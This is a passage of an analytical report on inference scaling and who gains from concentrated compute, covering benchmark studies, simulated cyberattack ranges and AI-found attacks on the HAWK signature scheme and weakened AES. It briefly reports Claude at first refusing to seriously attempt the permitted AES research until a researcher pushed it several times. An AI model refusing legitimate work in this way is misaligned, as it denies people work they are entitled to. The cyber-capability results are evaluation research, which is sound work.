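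Better verifiers may be possible for some tasks that lack them. Brown and colleagues read the working behind 105 correct answers to school maths problems and found that more than 90% of it was sound, even on problems that the model rarely got right. A good verifier could have used that working to pick out correct answers. A plan for negotiating with a rival state seems much harder to check quickly. By contrast, an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt to break into a computer system has worked, so extra attempts should help attackers far more than diplomats.

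### Search guided by a verifier

A verifier that can judge unfinished work saves a great deal of compute. Suppose a proof needs six steps and a model gets each one right one time in ten, so a complete attempt succeeds one time in a million. If a verifier can check each step as soon as the model writes it, the model needs only about ten tries per step, or 60 in all. Tree search uses this principle by trying several next steps, scoring each one, and spending most of the compute on continuing the best.

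Game-playing programs have long used extra computation at run time. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue searched more than 100 million positions per second. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go while searching far fewer, because one neural network proposed promising moves and another scored the resulting positions. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025). The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, so the same network was about as good as a professional without search and far better than any living player with it.

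The gains eventually stop. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. He varied the size of their search from one position to 512. Playing strength followed an S-curve, and it had to level off as the programs approached perfect play.

Outside games, scoring is usually the weak point of search. A model writing ordinary text has far more possible next steps than a Go player, and a half-finished argument is hard to judge. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that verifiers trained to do this scoring often work well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. If the scores are wrong, the search uses its compute on the wrong branches.

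### Revision after feedback

A model that revises its work can use information from its failed attempts, which is lost when each attempt is independent. A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and changes the program, often dozens of times. Brown and colleagues did not test revision, but expected that with it each attempt would use more computation and be more likely to succeed.

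A revision that takes three times as much compute as a fresh attempt has to be about three times as likely to work to be worthwhile. Revisions take more compute as earlier attempts accumulate, because the model has to process all of them. Sevilla estimates that Nvidia's newest chips could together produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request included 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the figure drops to 500 million, a fortieth as much.

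Revision also needs feedback that contains new information, such as an error message or the result of a failed experiment. A model that only rereads its own work may miss the same mistake again or replace a right answer with a wrong one, as R1-32B did when it reasoned for too long. More compute cannot speed up some feedback, such as the result of a drug trial or the reaction of a foreign government.

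### Teams of agents

An AI agent is a model that can act in steps towards a goal, for instance by running programs and searching files. A team of agents can divide up a large project, check one another's work and try several approaches at once. Large teams are already in use. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research division were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of its human staff (OpenAI, 2026). This figure measures effort and is only weak evidence of the work's value.

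*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on larger teams of agents. In some studies, adding agents improved performance on complex tasks, with the largest gains on the harder ones. But very similar agents produce overlapping work, so the returns can fall sharply. Teams that mix models, tools or roles can beat larger teams of identical agents. Simply running more copies of one model is therefore a poor way to use a big budget on a single problem.

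Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project can't be divided, 100 agents can finish it at most 9.2 times as fast as one agent, and 1,000 agents at most 9.9 times as fast. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes a broader version of this point about research. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell argues that they leave out how hard it is to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results.

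### Exchanging training for inference

Training and inference can partly replace each other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares training to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee has for a job. A less educated employee given a month may write as good a report as a better educated one given a day.

| Estimate | Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Extra inference needed |
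|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (2021) | Hex | 10-fold | 15-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) | Most language tasks | about 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) | Reasoning in steps, or tasks that split into easier parts | about 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) | Answers that are cheap to check | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |
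| Ruiloba Portilla (2026) | Difficult science questions | 10-fold | about 25-fold |

Jones expected inference to need much less compute than training and was surprised that the two were so close. His explanation was that training has to prepare a model for every position that might come up, while search only has to deal with the current one.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended the comparison to language models. They found that repeated attempts could replace about three orders of magnitude of training compute when answers were easy to check, but only one when they were hard to check. In at least some cases, combining two methods saved as much as the sum of their separate savings. They believed this was unusual, because methods that work in similar ways can interfere with each other, and they expected combinations to save at most about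 two or three orders of magnitude.

The most recent estimate comes from Ruiloba Portilla, who used public test results to compare models trained with about 10^25 operations with models trained with about 10^24. He concluded that matching the same performance with one-tenth of the training computation requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). His own token counts give a lower figure. To reach a score of 70%, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens and the others needed 111,300, a ratio of about 14 (1.16 orders of magnitude).

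Token counts also don't measure compute directly, because models with less training are usually smaller and do less calculation per token. By a rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson, the compute for one use of a model is roughly the square root of its training compute. Each token would then take about a third as much compute for the models with less training, so the increase in compute could be nearer fivefold. The models compared may also differ in more than their training compute, and the comparison leaves out repeated attempts. The estimate of 1.4 is consistent with earlier work, but it could easily be too high or too low.

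The gain from extra reasoning varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same increase in reasoning. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more.

These exchange rates hold only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*. Within that range, the best choice depends on how often the owner will use the model. A company with a billion users pays for more training to make each answer cheap, while someone who badly needs a single answer can pay for more inference instead. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted in 2023 that much more capable versions of the public models would exist, running on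 far more inference and too expensive to offer to everyone. A government is one of the few customers that could afford them.

### Ord's argument about use after release

Ord asks what would happen if training improved models only slowly from now on, and most further gains came from using more inference on each task after release. Three of his conclusions bear directly on concentrated compute: having the model would matter less and having chips to run it would matter more, fewer copies of a new model could run at once, and users would no longer get equal service.

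Ord's starting point is only partly right so far. According to Ruiloba Portilla, newer models score higher than older ones with the same number of tokens, so better models still account for much of the progress. Ord added in *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* that inference scaling works mainly for abilities whose results can be checked.

**Chips matter more than the model.** If running a model well costs far more than it used to, someone who steals the model or downloads an open-weight one for free saves only a small part of the total cost. Sharp and colleagues agree that once a model is freely available, compute limits what users can do, along with engineering skill and experience. The opening case is an example, since both countries have the same model.

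Ord notes an exception for people who want only a few answers, such as instructions for a weapon, and so don't need to run a model at scale. Inference scaling makes a stolen or open-weight model more useful to them, because a modest number of chips can raise its performance on those few tasks.

Model quality also matters. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget in Ruiloba Portilla's data. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking and related skills, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A government with many chips and only an open-weight model might make up some of that gap with extra inference, but doing so would use up part of its compute advantage.

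Ord's most ambitious example is a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times the normal inference to match one trained with 10^27. That multiple is plausible, since the match would take about 16,000 times the inference at Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4, and about 3,000 times at the 1.16 implied by his token counts. It is doubtful, though, that inference can replace that much training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores in single runs level off well before that point, and says this slightly weakens Ord's worry. Where answers are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson's figures allow for the example's three orders of magnitude. The example is believable for proofs and programs, but not for AI work in general.

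If every task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Even a very large owner therefore has to choose between many copies that produce ordinary work and far fewer that produce excellent work. But the owner can limit the extra compute to some tasks. If one task in a hundred gets a hundred times the usual amount and the rest get the usual amount, the total only roughly doubles.

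Supply is growing as well. Sevilla estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model increases 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would take less than four years to offset a hundredfold rise in demand.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a more basic objection. Models now use more tokens partly because they are doing bigger jobs. The measure that matters is the cost of the AI's work compared with a person's, which stays the same if a model uses a hundred times as many tokens to do work that would take a person a hundred times as long. The post suggests that this relative cost stayed about the same for most of the progress over 2025, though its graphs use invented data and only illustrate the idea. It also guesses that in areas where answers are easy to check, eight times the compute might let a model complete tasks twice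 as long. At that rate, a budget a thousand times larger would allow tasks about ten times as long.

The part of the argument about unequal service has held up best. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference per day at customer prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. An equal share of the world's compute would cost about $33 per person for a whole year, counting only the hardware.

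Service can become unequal without getting worse for most people. Sharp and colleagues point out that where the gains from extra inference taper off, a cheaper version may be good enough for most purposes. Sevilla expects a compute shortage to push everyday users towards smaller models, but expects those models to match today's best quickly.

How long the best service stays unaffordable depends on how fast costs fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. Solving about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December.

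In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord imagined a system that could do a person's work but cost $10,000 an hour instead of $1. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, the system would take four to six years to fall to $1 an hour. Until then, hardly anyone would use it for ordinary work, but a government could well pay $10,000 an hour for help breaking a code or designing a weapon.

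## What tests show about large inference budgets

A model's score on a test depends partly on how many tokens the testers let it use. Most testers allow fairly few because long runs are slow and expensive, so their scores can't show what a government with a great deal of compute would get from the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run several studies with much larger budgets and found that tens of millions of tokens per task help a great deal with some kinds of work and hardly at all with others.

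### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI models. The main experiment used five benchmarks and six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The results for the other two benchmarks, which test hacking skills, came from earlier AISI tests of an overlapping group of models.

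In the main experiment, each model made ten runs at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, counting both what it read and what it wrote. Whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five of the ten runs, the model learned only that each answer had been received. In the other five, it learned whether the answer was right or, on the medical questions, what score it got.

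The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget to the one in the study, with the spread between models after the ± sign. The last column adjusts for how much the budget grew, which ranged from 1.4-fold on TerminalBench to 625-fold on HealthBench.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
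| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
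| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

After the adjustment, TerminalBench looks much more like FrontierMath than like SWE-Bench Pro. Its figure is rough because it comes from a small increase in budget, but all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath result is also rough because there were only 12 problems. A gain of 11.7 points means about 1.4 more problems solved, and some models gained far more than others. The newer models may also have had some of these public problems in their training data.

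AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports a much larger gain for software, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because the table starts from usual budgets that were already as high as 16 million tokens. Beyond that point, longer runs could raise SWE-Bench Pro scores only slightly.

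All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The questions may mainly test medical knowledge that a model either has or lacks. The AI model that marked the answers may also have been too crude to detect further improvement.

McFadyen and colleagues generously counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even when the model could not know which one. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

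Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. New questions of this kind don't come with an answer key, so the lower figure is a better guide to how much a large budget would help with them.

Many runs never used up their budget because the researchers stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Without feedback, over 90% of runs ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench, a figure that includes runs that had already found the right answer. A larger budget makes no difference to a model that keeps repeating itself, though a different set-up might get it to try something else.

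### What newer models gain

Newer models solved more tasks than older ones on all six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues compared generations, and on most of them the gains were concentrated among the harder tasks. The newer models were also more consistent from run to run on every benchmark except HealthBench, and they saved tokens on four of the six. A large budget is therefore more useful with a newer model, mainly because the model can use it on tasks that earlier ones couldn't solve.

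AISI also measured this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, here 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

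Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so the gap between what users with small and large budgets could achieve widened with each generation of models. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Part of the gain from a larger budget comes from letting a model finish its task. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time it would take a person, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

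McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run (serial scaling) with ten runs a tenth as long (parallel scaling). They counted the ten short runs as a success if any of them solved the task. At full budgets, splitting the tokens across ten runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, and on HealthBench from 50.1% to 78.4%. It added about six points on TerminalBench and under three on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

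Splitting a token budget into several short runs helps only if each run is still long enough to make progress. On HealthBench, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro they needed at least 23 million. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This limits how much an owner of very large amounts of compute can gain by running many attempts at once.

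### Simulated cyberattacks

AISI has tested large budgets most thoroughly on hacking, where a model can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, used private sets of fairly narrow tasks. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved around 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained the most from larger budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

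To test models on longer attacks, AISI builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Achieving these gains required no particular skill from the person running the test.

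Better models improved results more than larger token budgets did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest, a nearly sixfold increase in eighteen months. Using ten times as many tokens multiplied progress by at most 1.6. In a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, even the latest models completed an average of fewer than two of the seven steps.

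The gap between models remains when all have a large budget. AISI and its American counterpart later gave several models up to 100 million tokens on the 32-step range. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra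 took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50.

Real networks would often be harder to attack. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that stop public versions of these models from helping with attacks.

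### Evidence of plateaus and falling returns

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores plateau in every release period, which seems to contradict AISI. Part of the disagreement is about how to draw the curve. If a success rate rises by five points with each doubling of the budget, going from 50 million to 100 million tokens adds as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but takes fifty times as many extra tokens. This appears as a straight line on AISI's charts, where each step along the axis multiplies the budget, even though the gain per extra token falls steeply.

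The rest of the disagreement between Ruiloba Portilla and AISI is real. In most of the six-month periods Ruiloba Portilla studied, the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. But he compared different models at different token counts, mostly on exam-style questions that gave them little to test or correct along the way, whereas AISI followed each model as it worked on long tasks.

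METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, has also seen plateaus. In a 2025 study, its researchers gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. METR (2026) notes that a score reported this way is not well defined if success rates never level off. AISI accepts that the steady gains it found in hacking may not extend to all software engineering.

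Returns on inference spending can fall sharply as a model approaches the limit of its ability. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines the costs behind METR's results. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work replaced on 45-minute tasks, but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. The cost per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, nearly 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. On 1.5-hour tasks, the limit of its ability, OpenAI's older model o3 cost $350 per hour, more than a human engineer, and failed half the time.

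Ord's figures imply that GPT-5's cost rises about tenfold when the length of a task doubles. That is close to the eightfold guess for easily checked work in *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*. AISI's increase from 2 to 14 hours implies that token use only about triples with each doubling. Ord's estimate is of the money spent on software tasks, while AISI's is of the tokens used on hacking tasks. The models also differ, as a two-hour task was near GPT-5's limit, but the best models in AISI's tests could do one with a small budget.

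Older models also tend to level off at smaller budgets than newer ones on the same benchmark. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving early, while most of the later ones were still gaining at larger budgets.

How a model uses its tokens matters as much as which model it is. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, comparing different ways of using the same number of tokens. When the budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the success rate for separate attempts stayed at around 80%, while the rate for repeated revision after feedback rose from 58% to 93%. With 20,000 tokens, revision solved nearly all the tasks. A tester who tried only separate attempts would have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

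Feedback is less useful when an agent is following the wrong plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that tried to improve other AI models. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks the agents plateaued because they spent the extra tokens refining their first strategy instead of looking for a better one.

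A long run may eventually be little better than many separate attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated solutions by comparing them in pairs, much as chess players are rated from their games, and proved that the rating of the best of many independent attempts rises with the logarithm of the budget. Once long-running agents had summarised their earlier work a few times, they improved no faster than this. Human experts in programming contests improved faster, apparently because they kept learning about the problem. If agents learned as well as those experts, large budgets would become more valuable than current curves suggest.

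### The attack on HAWK

Large budgets have also produced new knowledge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which computers use to check that a message comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review.

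The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. It cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version, from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems.

A team of AI agents found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. A single agent might have given up after rejecting the idea.

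*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by a cryptographer, says that the attack extends well-known tools, which the cryptographer thinks makes such work especially suitable for AI. A large budget may be less useful where nobody has yet invented the right tools.

Anthropic spent a similar amount on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. In about a week, Claude wrote a billion tokens and made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher is still secure. Claude at first refused to make a serious attempt because it considered the problem impossible, and a researcher had to push it several times to look for something new.

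Checking the AES result took longer than finding it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

Neither project shows how the chance of a discovery changes with the budget. Anthropic reports no results for the same work on a budget of $10,000 or $1 million, so it is unclear how much of the money was necessary.

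### Who can afford large runs

The price of the same number of tokens varies greatly between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of using 100 million tokens on a cyber range. DeepSeek V4-Pro is by far the cheapest model compared, but it doesn't get as far as the others.

| Run | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100 million | $1.19 |
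| Narrow hacking task, average (AISI) | up to 50 million | about $10 |
| Cyber range, GLM-5.2 | 100 million | about $46 |
| Cyber range, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 100 million | about $85 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 73.1 million | $168 |
| Attack on HAWK (Anthropic) | not stated | about $100,000 |
| Attack on weakened AES (Anthropic) | 1 billion written | about $100,000 |

None of these sums is out of reach for anyone but a state. A small company, a university department or a criminal gang could find $100,000 for something it badly wanted. Even a person with an equal share of the world's compute, worth about $33 a year, could afford a $168 run after saving for five years. The HAWK attack would use up a year's shares from about 3,000 people. (These comparisons set customer prices against the bare cost of hardware, so people who ran an open-weight model on their own share might not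 have to wait as long.)

Access to models is currently often a bigger obstacle than money. AISI could test OpenAI's models without their safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. But open-weight models are only months behind, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking during 2027. A government that relies on exclusive access to a model may therefore have little time to use that advantage.

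States have a clearer advantage in the number of projects they can pay for. $5 billion would rent 216,000 H100-equivalents for a year, or pay for 50,000 projects the size of the HAWK attack. A government could examine every important cipher and a great deal of software without having to guess where the weaknesses were.

A government running 50,000 projects would still need to check the results. If each result took two researchers nearly a month to verify, as the AES attack did, checking them all would take about 8,000 years of expert work. Computers can do most of the checking when an attack either works or fails. In other kinds of research, a government could run out of experts to check results long before it ran out of compute.

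### What a far larger budget would add

Suppose a score rises by b points with every tenfold increase in budget. An actor with r times another's budget then scores higher by:

b × log₁₀(r)

At the FrontierMath rate of 11.7 points per tenfold increase in budget, ten times the budget adds about 12 points, a thousand times adds 35, and a hundred thousand times adds 58. The largest of these budgets is 10,000 times the smallest, but its advantage in points is only five times as large.

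Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%. Models averaged 62.5% on FrontierMath with the full budget in a single run, and extending the line to a hundred thousand times as many tokens would give a score of 121%.

The length of task a model can complete has no such maximum, so it may better indicate what a very large budget would achieve. But the estimate depends almost entirely on which results one extrapolates from. The table uses the rates implied by AISI's hacking results and by Ord's figures for GPT-5.

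| Budget compared with a rival's | FrontierMath points | Task length at AISI's rate | Task length at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | +12 | 4.5 times as long | 2 times as long |
| 1,000 times | +35 | 89 times | 8 times |
| 100,000 times | +58 | 1,800 times | 34 times |

AISI's rate in the last row implies that a model that can now do a 14-hour task could do a single project that would take a person about twelve working years. At Ord's rate, the project would take a person about twelve working weeks. Being able to do the twelve-year project would be an enormous advantage over a rival, but being able to do the twelve-week one might not be.

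No test comes close to settling what very large inference budgets can do. AISI's studies of cyber ranges cover one tenfold increase, from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The AES project wrote a billion tokens, and a recent model used up to a billion on one task in Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch. A hundred thousand times AISI's limit would be 10 trillion tokens, which would cost about $23 million at the price of the Zero Energy runs. A government could easily pay that.

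Time would be a bigger problem than money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. At the same speed, a run a thousand times as long would take nearly two years, and one a hundred thousand times as long about 176 years. Anyone who wanted results sooner would have to divide the work among many agents. Most of AISI's curves come from single long runs, so they can't show how well that would work.

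The extrapolation could also be too low. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and describe their results as a lower limit on what extra inference can achieve. A small gain can also be important if it lets a model finish a task. On the 32-step range, Kimi K3 usually stopped about halfway, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

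## One large pool compared with equal shares per person

A larger budget gives better results, but the two countries in the opening case have the same amount of compute. The 100 million people could do anything the government can if they all agreed to use their compute for one purpose. The government's advantage is that it doesn't need anyone's agreement. It can put every chip on one problem today, keep the answer to itself and start on another problem tomorrow. This helps a great deal with urgent or secret work but hardly at all with everyday work.

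A smaller version of the case is easier to calculate. Suppose one director has 1,000 units of compute a day, and 1,000 other people have one unit a day each. Everyone runs the same model. The table compares the director's pool with the 1,000 people, first when each works alone and then when they all cooperate.

| Work to be done | One pool | 1,000 people working alone | 1,000 people cooperating |
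|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate tasks, 10% chance per unit | 100 solved | 100 solved | 100 solved |
| One hard task, 0.1% chance per unit | 63% chance | 0.1% chance for each person who tries | 63% chance |
| Tasks that need 100 units on the same day | 10 a day | none | 10 a day |
| Tasks that need 100 units over any period | 10 a day | 1,000 on day 100 | 10 a day |

### Many separate tasks

Suppose each of the 1,000 people has a different task, such as their own tax form, and every unit spent on a task has a 10% chance of completing it. One unit per task completes about 100 tasks. If the director instead put ten units on each of 100 tasks, only about 65 would be completed. Returns diminish because a second unit helps only when the first has failed, so it adds nine percentage points instead of ten. Pooling therefore adds nothing here, because the director can do no better than spread the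 units equally.

The pool does better when needs are uneven. If half the people have no task that day, their 500 units go unused and the other half complete about 50 tasks. A director could give two units to each of the 500 tasks and complete about 95. Ord notes that a user can spend a thousand times as much inference on a hard maths problem as on a simple one, so the gain from moving compute between tasks could be large. But people without tasks could also lend their units to those who need them, and the group with equal shares would then complete as many tasks as the pool.

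For many personal uses, an equal share may be enough. One person's share of the world's compute is worth about $33 a year. That would buy around 14 million tokens a year, or 39,000 a day, at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. In AISI's tests, scores on hard medical questions stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. A person could therefore ask two such questions a day and get answers about as good as a government would get from the same model.

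### One hard task

Now suppose there is a single task, and each unit has a 0.1% chance of solving it. By the formula for repeated attempts, 1,000 units have a 63% chance of solving it. The 1,000 people do as well as the pool if they all try the task and whoever solves it tells the rest.

Some of them may well not join. Each person who joins gives up a whole unit but raises the chance of success by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and those who don't join still get the answer if others find and publish it. If only 100 people join, the chance of success drops to 9.5%.

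A director can also avoid duplicated work. Suppose there are 1,000 possible approaches, only one of which works, and one unit is enough to test one approach. The pool tests each approach once and is certain to find the right one. If 1,000 people each pick an approach at random, they leave about 37% of the approaches untested on average, so they succeed only about 63% of the time. They could fix this by signing up for approaches on a public list, so the director's advantage here is avoiding the work of keeping such a list and getting people to follow it.

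The bigger difference is who ends up with the answer. The director always has it, but among the 1,000 people, the finder may publish it, sell it or say nothing. Publishing a medicine or a proof makes everyone better off, but a weakness in a rival's cipher is valuable only while the rival doesn't know about it. A thousand people would struggle to keep such a secret, and 100 million could not. The pool's advantage is therefore much greater in espionage than in medicine.

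### Tasks that need many units

Some tasks are too big for one unit. If a task needs 100 units on the same day, perhaps because of a deadline, the pool can do ten such tasks a day, while a person working alone can't do any.

AISI's tests give some idea of how long a run must be to be useful. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs beat one long run only when the total number of tokens exceeded a threshold. The threshold was about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, between 5 and 10 million on TerminalBench, and between 9 and 10 million on FrontierMath.

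One person's yearly share could cover these totals, so people with equal shares could still do long runs. They would have to run the task slowly, or lend time to someone else now and get it back later, because unused chip time can't be stored.

If each of the 1,000 people runs a 100-unit task on their own unit, they all finish on day 100. The pool also completes 1,000 such tasks in 100 days, but it finishes ten every day, so the average task is done around day 50. If the people lend units to one another, they can also finish ten a day, and they only have to settle whose tasks run first. They have to do so by agreement or by setting a price, whereas the director decides the order for the pool.

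One person would have to save for about 3,000 years to run a project the size of the HAWK attack. The government could run one in 60 hours on about 0.4% of its chips, so it could run more than 200 at once. If everyone in the other country contributed a tenth of a cent, they could run the same project, but someone would have to propose it and collect the money.

### Why a share can't be a piece of hardware

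So far we have assumed that compute can be divided into shares of any size, but real hardware comes in discrete units. One person's share, a five-hundredth of a chip, is far smaller than the smallest useful unit.

Memory is the most obvious obstacle. To run at a useful speed, a model's parameters have to be in the chips' fast memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. A 500-gigabyte model therefore needs seven chips, which is the combined share of about 3,500 people if there are about 500 people per chip. Many current models are much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*. It would need 35 chips at one byte per parameter, the combined share of about 17,500 people, and 18 chips at half a byte. These figures leave out the memory used by each user's conversation. Newer chips have more memory, which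 lowers the numbers somewhat.

A large model also wastes most of a chip's speed if it serves one person at a time. To produce a token, the chip must read the parameters it is using from memory, and it does about two operations with each one. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations in the same time, or roughly 590 operations per byte. With one byte per parameter, a single request uses about a third of 1% of the chip's calculating speed. But once the chip has read a parameter it can use it for many requests, so it would take around 300 requests at once to keep the chip fully busy. (In practice, the chip also has to read separate notes for each conversation, so it never gets the full benefit.)

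This is why taking turns would waste most of a chip's capacity. If 500 people each had the chip alone for about three minutes a day, each would get only as much work from it as it can do in about half a second at full speed. Each would get far more if they all used it at the same time.

Chips that run one model together also need very fast connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A home internet connection often uploads at about 60 megabits per second, tens of thousands of times slower than the links inside a server. Seven people in separate houses, with one chip each, would have enough memory for the 500-gigabyte model but would wait a long time for every answer.

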